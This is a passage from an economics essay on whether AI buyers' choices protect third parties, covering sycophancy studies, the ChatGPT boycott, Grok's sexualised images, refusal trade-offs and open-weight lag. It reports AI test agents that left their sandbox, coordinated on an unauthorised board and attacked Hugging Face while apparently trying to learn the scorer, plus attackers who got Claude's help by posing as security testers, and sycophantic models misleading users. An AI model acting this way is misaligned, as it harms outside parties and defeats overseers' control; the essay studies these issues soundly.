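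Buyers also respond only to harm that they know about and believe they can prevent. A man with w = 0.5 would leave A if he knew that it cost other people $10, since 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is greater than 3. If he thought the cost was $4, he would stay, since 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is less than 3. To predict what buyers will choose, we therefore need to measure what they believe about the harm as well as how much they care about it.

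### Laboratory markets and self-driving cars

The closest measurements of w come from experiments in which people trade for real money. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply, harming a third party, or spend more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many consumers and many firms persistently chose to avoid the harm. The responsible product sold at a higher price, which shows that its buyers were willing to pay to protect someone else. A buyer who pays an extra $1 to spare a stranger a loss of $5 has a w of at least 0.2.

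Bartling and Weber (2013), in an earlier paper with the same title, found that responsible behaviour generally survived when they increased competition among sellers or limited what consumers knew. This is good evidence against the view that markets drive w to zero by letting firms that produce cheaply undercut the others. It is also encouraging for AI, where competition is fierce and users know little about what a model does to other people.

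But the level of concern depended on where the experiment took place. In the working paper that preceded the 2015 article, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2014) report that production harmful to third parties was significantly more common in markets in China than in Switzerland. In both countries, consumers in a market also showed less concern than people who made a comparable choice on their own, though the difference was much smaller in Switzerland. Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising consumers' incomes in such a market increased the share of responsible purchases. So w depends on buyers' circumstances and is not a fixed trait. For a developer selling worldwide, it would vary from place to place and presumably be lower where customers are poor.

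Conscientious buyers could also avoid harming others more easily in the experiments than they can in the market for AI. They knew how the product caused harm, and a better product removed or reduced that harm. A chatbot's user would have to work out whether its refusals protect anyone and whether its slant misleads anyone.

Self-driving cars are more like AI models, because who gets hurt depends on the machine's values. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six surveys about cars that would minimize deaths in an unavoidable accident, even if the passenger would die. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which reviews these surveys, respondents overwhelmingly agreed that this was the moral way to program a car, but were considerably less willing to buy a car programmed that way. They wanted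 other people to drive these cars. As their willingness to buy a car that protected its passengers rose, their willingness to buy one that minimized deaths fell.

Respondents who pictured themselves alone in the car still slightly preferred to buy the one that minimised deaths, but those who pictured a relative riding with them were especially reluctant to buy it. In the terms used here, they gave strangers considerable weight against their own lives and much less against the lives of their families. The surveys measured only what people expected to do, and the stakes were far higher than in choosing a chatbot. A buyer needs much less concern for others to give up $3 worth of convenience than to put his daughter at risk. Even so, the surveys show that people can approve of a value without being willing to buy a product that follows it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* also reports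 that respondents disapproved of rules requiring cars that minimise deaths and said such rules would make them less likely to buy a car.

This should make us cautious about surveys that ask people what values they want AI models to have. Someone may sincerely say that chatbots should refuse to write malicious rumours, just as they might say that cars should spare pedestrians, and then be annoyed when their own chatbot refuses to write one for them.

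Much of the spending on AI comes from firms, and there is less reason to expect them to care about effects on other people. A manager who prefers a scrupulous model buys it with shareholders' money, and competitors may not do the same. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) observes that the public usually suffers the harm from hazards such as disinformation, while the organisations that deploy the models answer for it only if a court finds them liable. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) makes a similar point about firms that let AI agents work on their own. A firm has good reason to care if an agent diverts computing capacity to some task of its own, because the firm loses useful work. It has less reason to care if the agent damages other firms, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Some firms in the Swiss experiments also avoided harm, which partly counters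 this argument, but the people playing those firms had no shareholders.

### When the model hides the harm

A buyer may care about other people and still ignore his effect on them because the model has misled him about it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in quarrels, where the outsider is the person on the other side. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

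Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, all participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the situation.

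| Experiment | Conviction of being in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| First imagined dispute | +62% | −28% |
| Second imagined dispute | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic answers with people who got the others. The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, so they may be smaller in ordinary life than in the other experiments, although those participants had only one conversation. Cheng and colleagues also found that half of the participants who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with three quarters of the rest.

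People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to come back to it with similar questions. A developer that measures success by ratings and return visits would therefore have a reason to keep the sycophancy, and Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct it.

It is more likely that participants came away thinking they had less to make up for than that they didn't care about the people they had quarrelled with. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and some participants called such models "objective" or "fair". The experimenters also assigned each participant one kind of answer, so nobody chose between a sycophantic model and an honest one after reading a description of the effects. In terms of the last example, the model didn't reduce w, but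 it made a loss of $10 look like one of $4.

The experiments also can't show what a more neutral answer would do, because every reply either endorsed the user's conduct or disapproved of it. All the participants lived in the United States, and the study recorded their intentions, not whether they made peace. But the mechanism does not depend on anyone being selfish, and it affects the information that a buyer who cares about other people would need in order to leave.

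### Caring buyers who still buy too much

Even if buyers care about effects on other people and know the facts, their concern might not be enough. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) shows that consumers who count the harm to others in full can still buy too much of a harmful product.

A driver who worries about the climate might buy ten litres less petrol. This lowers the price slightly, so other drivers buy, say, four litres more, and the world burns only six litres less. If the driver cares about consequences, he will weigh his sacrifice against the harm from six litres rather than ten, so he will give up less petrol. If every driver who cares reasons this way, together they burn more than they would if each counted the full harm of every litre, and more than would be best for everyone.

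In the example of models A and B, if other people's extra use of A offset 40% of the harm that a buyer avoided by leaving, he would prevent only $6 of harm. He would then leave only if w were above 0.5, instead of 0.3.

The effect depends on the price falling, which depends on how much it costs to supply more. Oil costs more to extract as producers turn to harder wells, so lower demand brings the price down. But once a developer has trained an AI model, answering the millionth request costs about as much as answering the first. The subscription price therefore does not fall when one customer cancels, and no one else uses the model more as a result. With flat costs, the buyer who leaves A prevents the whole $10, and the result of Kaufmann and his co-authors gives little reason to discount his effort.

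This conclusion needs qualifying when computing power is scarce. If a developer has too few chips to serve all its customers and limits how much each may use, any capacity one buyer gives up goes to someone else. In the extreme case, that person does just as much harm with it, so leaving prevents no harm until the shortage eases, however large w is.

However, one buyer's departure may prevent more harm than that buyer's own use would have done, because training has a fixed cost. The developer has to recover that cost from its customers, so if some leave, it must charge the rest more or spend less on its next model. Either may drive more customers away.

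Buyers who leave may also affect a model through the feedback they stop giving, apart from any effect on price. Developers learn from users' reactions, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If the users who care most about outsiders leave, the remaining reactions come from people who care less, and the developer may adjust the model to suit them. This is conjecture, but if it is right, a conscientious user might do more good by staying and pressing the thumbs-down button.

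### The boycott of ChatGPT

In the best-known case of users changing AI supplier on moral grounds, users left ChatGPT after OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Many of those who left said they were thinking of other people. Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* describes worries about mass surveillance and the use of AI in war. One man quoted in Common Dreams' *'Don't Support Bootlickers'* wrote that companies which supported wars of aggression could not profit from him. So some users have a w above zero and act on it.

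It is hard to establish how many did so. Mint's *Mass exodus looms for OpenAI* cites the market research firm Sensor Tower for the 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls on the Saturday after the announcement. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. These percentages compare one day with another, so we can't turn them into a number of users without knowing how many people delete ChatGPT on an ordinary day.

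A campaign called QuitGPT first claimed that more than 1.5 million people had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT, and in March it raised the figure to 2.5 million. Several outlets reported this as the number who had pledged to leave, but according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), the count also included people who had only shared news of the boycott on social media. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if all 2.5 million had left, it would have lost less than 0.3% of them.

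People also had reasons other than the contract to leave ChatGPT. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* notes that the jump in removals fell on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and interprets the jump as a sign that the war was unpopular. The war can't explain why downloads of Claude had already risen on the Friday before, but publicity about Anthropic's dispute with the government might. QuitGPT itself gave several reasons for leaving, including a $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political fund by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Someone who left because he disliked a company's politics may have been expressing his own political loyalty rather than concern for people the company had harmed.

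Those who left also gave up very little. Claude does most of what ChatGPT does, and switching takes a few minutes. If ChatGPT was worth only 50 cents a month more to a user than Claude, and he thought his subscription did $10 of damage a month, he would have switched with a w just above 0.05. We therefore can't infer much from the episode about what people would do if the more considerate model were noticeably worse, as B is in the example.

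The campaign was still running in the summer. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, described it in June as a youth-led movement that was attracting attention. A week later, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported QuitGPT's claim that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. That is far below the March figure, but the new count covered only pledges, so the difference doesn't show that people had gone back to ChatGPT. Some of those who pledged may also not have cancelled. Sensor Tower's figures cover only a few days in February and March, so they don't show how many of those who deleted the app had reinstalled it by June.

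The protest may have had more influence than its size suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and SlashGear reports that he planned to add protections against surveillance to the contract. Those protections would benefit people who had never paid OpenAI. But the company also faced hostile press coverage and open disappointment among its staff, so we can't credit the change to lost subscriptions.

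QuitGPT's organisers later moved from asking people to use their power as customers to asking them to use their power as voters. Their site *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups that asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman helped to set up. The organisers say the fund aims to block the regulation of AI.

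## Help with harming other people

Some users want a model because it will help them harm other people. A man who wants a fake nude picture of a colleague benefits from a model that will make one, but the picture harms her. He won't avoid that model for her sake, so buyers' choices can protect her only if other customers put pressure on developers. Most of those customers would never make such a picture, but they often have their own reasons to prefer a model that refuses less.

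### Why refusals cost a developer customers

A developer can rarely tell from a request what the person will do with the answer. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask how much of a drug is fatal. A firm that tests its clients' security needs much the same knowledge as someone who breaks into networks. A model that refuses all such requests mostly turns away people who meant no harm, a failing usually called over-refusal. Those people can switch to a model that answers, so willingness to help attracts honest customers as well as dishonest ones.

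Suppose a model receives a million borderline requests each month, and one in 10,000 comes from someone who means harm. A refusal costs a harmless user $1 in time and annoyance. The model's help raises a harmful user's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and each success costs a victim $200,000. Refusing every request would cost the 999,900 harmless users about $1 million. Answering every request would lead to about 10 more successes among the 100 harmful users, costing victims $2 million. The model should therefore refuse, even though almost everyone it turns away is harmless.

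More generally, let p be the share of requests that come from harmful users, u the increase in their chance of success, H the loss when they succeed, and b the value of an answer to a harmless user. Refusing is better when

p × u × H > (1 − p) × b

In the example, the left side is $2 per request and the right side is almost $1. If the model's help raised the chance of success by only 2 percentage points, the left side would fall to 40 cents and the model should answer. Very large losses can outweigh very small chances. If one request in a million came from someone trying to start an epidemic that would do $10 trillion of damage, and the model's help raised that person's chance of success by one in a million, answering would still cause an average of $10 of damage per request.

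All the drawbacks of the refusals fall on harmless users, who get almost none of the benefit, so even a very conscientious one has little reason to accept them. The buyer who gave up model A did so because his use of it hurt other people. A nurse's questions hurt nobody, so even if she cared about strangers' losses as much as her own, she could correctly conclude that she does no damage by choosing the more permissive model. Choosing the stricter model would protect a victim only if it helped persuade the developer to change what it offers everyone.

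Refusals can also hurt outsiders, because harmless users often work on other people's behalf. During a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, used a model called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The value b in the formula should still include whatever an answer is worth to the people the user protects. A developer can reduce the conflict by checking who its customers are and giving professionals more help, although the checks are a nuisance.

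### The images made with Grok

Grok offered sexual content that many rival products blocked. TechSpot reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for it in August 2025. Such content need not harm anyone when the people in it are imaginary. But at the end of December, users of X, the social network xAI owns, began asking Grok's account to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The account posted the results publicly.

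Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They had AI models sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and judged about 65% to be sexualised. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies more than 23,000 overall. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group did not examine the prompts, so its figures mix altered photographs with pictures of invented people. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized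 Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of another large sample. The estimates vary with the definition used.

Some of the victims were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seem to have been ordinary users of X. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote in response to a picture of herself.

On 8 January X limited the account's image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. Nolan (2026) reported that victims and lawmakers called the limit "insulting". A fee deters some users, much as a tax would, but the money from those who stayed went to xAI, not to the women in the pictures.

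About a week later, X said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private. A European Union ban on tools that digitally undress people took effect in December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

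Grok's share of daily chatbot users rose during the scandal over its images, from 12% in December to 15.2% in January, its highest level, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Kantrowitz (2026) notes that downloads surged just as news of the images broke. He also reports that Grok's share in the United States had been only 1.6% a year earlier, so most of its growth came before the scandal. X's head of product said on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images.

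Grok downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to figures relayed by Social Media Today. Some people may have lost interest once Grok stopped making the pictures they wanted, but the publicity may also have faded, and some people may already have had the app. The attention didn't bring in many subscribers either. The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* reports that roughly 0.174% of surveyed US consumers and workers paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026. We can't conclude that the images made money for xAI. But users deleted ChatGPT in large numbers over a military contract, and there is no sign that users left Grok in a similar way over the pictures.

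### When one willing supplier is enough

A man whom one model refuses can try another. Economists would describe the protection that refusals give his victim as a public good, meaning something that all share whether or not they pay for it. They had traditionally assumed that the total supply of such a good is the sum of what everyone contributes, as when neighbours each give money for a park. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that in some cases it equals the smallest contribution, because each person is responsible for one link of a chain. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions, the total is

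X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

*Weakest-link protection* is only as strong as the least careful supplier makes it. The term comes from the weakest-link rule in Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*.

Suppose five suppliers offer equally good models and switching between them costs nothing. Four refuse to serve the 100 harmful users in the earlier example, and the fifth serves everyone. All 100 go to the fifth, so victims still lose $2 million a month. The four strict suppliers also annoy their harmless customers and lose some of them to the fifth. Each strict supplier has lost business without protecting anyone, which gives it a commercial reason to relax its refusals. If it did, critics would find it hard to identify anyone who was harmed as a result.

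Hirshleifer was more optimistic. He showed that people undersupply a public good much less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions simply add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed in the laboratory, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, that people are least inclined to leave the work to others when the smallest contribution determines the total, because anyone who does less than the rest also gets less of the good himself. The fifth supplier lacks this incentive, since the losses fall on strangers and it gains the customers whom the others turn away. Hirshleifer's result would apply to a catastrophe that threatened the suppliers themselves, such as an engineered epidemic. Even then, one supplier who thought the danger exaggerated could undo the caution of the rest.

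In practice, suppliers differ in quality and ease of use, and many people who would do harm won't go to much trouble over it. Tools for making fake sexual images existed before Grok. Conger and colleagues cite research finding that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced about 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, but it suggests that most people who used Grok this way had not been using the alternatives. If 40 of the 100 harmful users in the example gave up after a refusal, the four strict suppliers would save victims $800,000 a month.

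More determined people find another way when a model refuses to help. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Restricting Grok also left other sources of fake nudes. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes much further than Grok.

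### What a few months' delay is worth

The fifth supplier need not be a company that runs a service, because anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) its developer has published. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often easily reverse that training.

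Open models are less capable than the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Refusals by closed models can therefore protect outsiders until open models catch up. AISI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, have estimated how long this takes. The table includes earlier and later estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Ability measured | Source and date of estimate | Lag of open models |
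|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Attacking computers | AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Attacking computers | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Attacking computers | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ, so the small changes in the table don't establish a trend. AISI also cautions that its July result doesn't show whether open models will match the large jump in ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

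Suppose that every closed developer refuses to help with a new kind of attack that would cost victims $2 million a month, and that no open model can help with it for six months. The refusals save victims $12 million. After that, attackers can download a model that will help. By then the closed models will have gained new abilities, and refusals can protect people from their misuse for another six months. If the lag stays the same, refusals by closed models will always protect people from misuse of the newest abilities, but will give much weaker protection against misuse of older ones. A developer should be strictest about things that only the newest models can do. Refusing help that people can get from any downloadable model mostly inconveniences harmless users, except where, as with Grok, a convenient service attracts people who wouldn't bother with a download.

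The value of the delay also depends on what potential victims can do with it. AISI regards it as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models and attackers don't yet have equally good ones without the same safeguards. But publishing a fix can itself help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Potential victims can do nothing to prepare for some other harms, and six months' warning would not have helped the women in Grok's pictures.

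### How much a model adds

In the worked example, refusing was right when the model's help raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points and wrong when it raised it by 2. This increase is very hard to measure for the gravest harms. The most careful attempt is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous exchanges.

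Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure. However, so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results are weak evidence of a modest effect. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences across all participants was statistically significant. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

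The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not make novices competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the danger today, because the models it used are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could spot the mistakes that misled novices. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the organisers did for the participants.

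Much of the evidence on computer crime comes from developers, who can see how people use the models they host. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort money from them. Another had used Claude to write ransomware for sale, which Anthropic thought he could not have produced alone. In November Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, though Claude's output sometimes included made-up findings.

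Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests. The group got help by passing off its attacks as security testing, which honest customers also ask for. The reports can't show how common such crimes are, because each developer sees only its own service and decides what to publish. A criminal who runs an open model on his own computer won't appear in the reports.

### Whether the wrongdoer alone is responsible

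Defenders of buyer choice can reply that people are responsible for the harm they do, whatever tools they use. If a poisoner learned from library books, for example, people don't blame the library. X's spokesperson similarly said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On this view, the law should punish wrongdoers and let everyone else use whichever model they like.

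The reply is right that a fraudster is still guilty if a model wrote his letters, but his guilt doesn't settle what the model should have done. An effect on an outsider can be an externality of the product even when the customer is to blame for it, as with the violent customers of Pigou's brewer. Punishment also protects people only if the authorities can identify and reach the offender, and they will often fail when he uses an anonymous account or belongs to a group that a foreign government protects.

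The comparison with a library becomes less convincing as the model does more of the work. A poisoner who uses a library has to find the right book, understand it and act on it himself. The novices in the biology trial also had to do the laboratory work themselves, and the models gave them little measurable help. The ransomware seller relied more heavily on the model, if Anthropic was right that he couldn't have made his product alone. With Grok, the user typed a short request, and xAI's service made the picture and published it. If a print shop altered a stranger's photograph at a customer's request and put the result in its window, we would blame the shop as well as the customer. xAI is in much the same position, because it chose how its service would respond to such requests.

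A developer can fairly plead ignorance when a request looks innocent. If its model answers a dosage question from a poisoner posing as a nurse, the developer may have struck the right balance and been unlucky. Requests to undress a woman in a photograph are different, because the harm is visible in the request. In the formula, p is high, and refusing deprives harmless users of very little.

### Harm before any sale

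In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems when the agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. No customer was involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

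Different model values could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since agents firmly disposed to stay within the limits of a test would have left it alone. But buyers choose among developers' products, and these agents did their damage during a test, so no buyer could have weighed the risk to Hugging Face beforehand or picked a supplier whose agents were safer to test. Customers could leave OpenAI after hearing about the attack, and the fear of losing them gives a developer some reason to be careful, but this depends on someone tracing the damage to its source. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If OpenAI had not made the connection, its customers might never have known they had a reason to leave.

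## Effects on public discussion and shared knowledge

Fraud, fake nudes and break-ins harm particular victims, but a model can also affect how much a whole country knows and how well its people argue, and then almost everyone is an outsider. Someone who never uses a chatbot is still affected by what chatbot users around him believe about vaccines or rents. If his neighbours check claims before repeating them, he gets better information without paying for it, so well-informed discussion is a public good. Its quality depends on what millions of people read and repeat, so each careful person improves it a little, whereas the protection that refusals give depends mainly on the least careful supplier.

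Discussion gets worse, in the sense that matters here, when people become less likely to discover their mistakes, not merely when they reach conclusions someone dislikes.

### One choice among ten million

Suppose a country has ten million adults, who all use a chatbot. Each can choose an agreeable model, which assures users that their opinions are well founded, or a candid one, which also mentions the evidence against them. The agreeable model is more pleasant to talk to, so it is worth $3 a month more to its user. But its users repeat more mistakes and listen less. Each of them does $10 of damage a month to public discussion, spread evenly over all ten million people, so each person's share of the damage from one user is a ten-thousandth of a cent.

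The table shows how one of these people, Daniel, fares each month compared with a country in which everybody uses the candid model.

| | Everyone else uses the candid model | Everyone else uses the agreeable model |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel uses the candid model | $0 | −$10 |
| Daniel uses the agreeable model | +$3 | −$7 |

Daniel is $3 better off with the agreeable model, whatever the others choose. The same is true of everyone, so they all choose it, and each ends up $7 worse off than if they had all chosen the candid one. Even if Daniel understands this and values public discussion highly, he has little reason to switch, because his own choice has almost no effect on it.

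Let b be a buyer's own advantage from the agreeable model, h the damage that his use of it does, and n the number of people who share that damage equally. A buyer who thinks only of himself will choose the candid model if h/n is greater than b. Everyone would gain from a general switch if h is greater than b. The dilemma therefore arises when

h/n < b < h

If a buyer gains $3 (b) by choosing the less candid model, and that choice does $10 of damage (h) spread evenly across the group, three flatmates arguing among themselves would each choose the candid model, since each would suffer $3.33 of the damage he did. Four flatmates would not, because each would suffer only $2.50. In a country of ten million, buyers will choose the candid model only if they care enough about one another (w above 0.3), as in the choice between models C and D.

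The buyers themselves suffer the harm here, but each of them controls very little of it. Daniel made only one of the ten million choices that affect him, and consenting to his own model's values didn't mean consenting to the effects of everyone else's. If he gives up the agreeable model, he loses his $3 benefit and still suffers almost all of the $10 harm.

The dollar figures are invented, and there would be no dilemma if the damage were only $1 per user.

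### Using what one wishes nobody had

Something like Daniel's position exists in real markets. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then asked what the students would pay, or need to be paid, if everyone taking part at their university had to deactivate too. The students knew their answers could lead to real offers, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

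| Situation, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User quits while others carry on | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| User quits while others are offered money to quit | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participants on campus quit, average user | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus quit, average including non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The average user therefore wanted to keep the app as long as others had it, but would have paid to remove it from the whole campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wished everyone in their circle could lose the app, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

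Economists usually measure a product's value to its users by what they would pay to keep it, assuming other people's use stays the same. By that measure, TikTok is worth $55 to the average user. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this measure fails when a product's popularity makes non-users worse off. A buyer may prefer having the product to going without it while everyone else has it, yet still wish it didn't exist. This weakens the claim that buyer choice improves welfare, even where every buyer is well informed and nobody outside the market suffers.

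The experiment was limited to students, and their answers weren't entirely consistent. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus for the four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Perhaps more people want a break from TikTok than want to abolish it. Daniel's case is also different, since he likes his agreeable model and isn't afraid of missing out. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how much damage chatbots do, but it does show that their sales don't rule out such damage.

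### Models that agree with their users

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* tested how agreeable chatbots, like the model in the example, affect people's opinions and whether people want them. Its three experiments involved 3,285 people and four political topics. Participants preferred chatbots that endorsed their beliefs to ones that challenged them, and chose the endorsing ones when they could. Brief conversations with endorsing chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Participants also thought the endorsing chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so someone who wanted a fair model might well pick one that flattered them.

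The endorsing chatbots made people more extreme by presenting facts one-sidedly, but people enjoyed them because they felt validated. A developer might therefore be able to keep most of the appeal and remove most of the harm by training a model to be warm towards its user and balanced about the facts.

The effects came from chatbots instructed to agree or disagree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann tested more ordinary advice. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give to someone else, or whether to support a public policy. After participants indicated which way they were leaning, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to a more sycophantic version, and some to neither. Conlon and Schwardmann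 measured polarisation as the gap between the final choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. The narrowing was statistically significant in ten of the 30 tasks, and the gap widened significantly in only one. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less but did not widen it. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap. It probably narrowed instead because even a sycophantic chatbot mentions things its user hadn't considered. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

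Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with the political experiments, where people preferred a chatbot that endorsed their views to one that contradicted them. Together the results suggest that people want some agreement, but not as much as possible. If so, competition won't push developers to make chatbots flatter users without limit. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

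This is the best evidence against the pessimistic version of the example, but it may not fully apply to public debate. Many of the tasks rewarded participants for choosing well, so they had a reason to want good advice. A man may lose his savings if a chatbot flatters him about a bad investment, but if it flatters him about immigration policy, the harm is spread across the whole country and he doesn't notice it. The tasks did include public policy, and the effect was no weaker in moral decisions than in others. Still, people may be most willing to accept flattery on questions where their mistakes mainly affect others.

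People's trust in a model also depends on whether it shares their opinion. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK spent a few minutes discussing topics such as taxes on the rich with a chatbot that took one side. They found the chatbot more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it was on their side, though agreement accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in trust. But people's opinions changed more when the chatbot disagreed with them.

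A buyer who relies on his own impressions would thus tend to pass over the model most likely to change his mind. This is a loss to public discussion only if he was wrong. Eder and colleagues chose the chatbot's side at random, so the change they measured doesn't show whether people's views improved.

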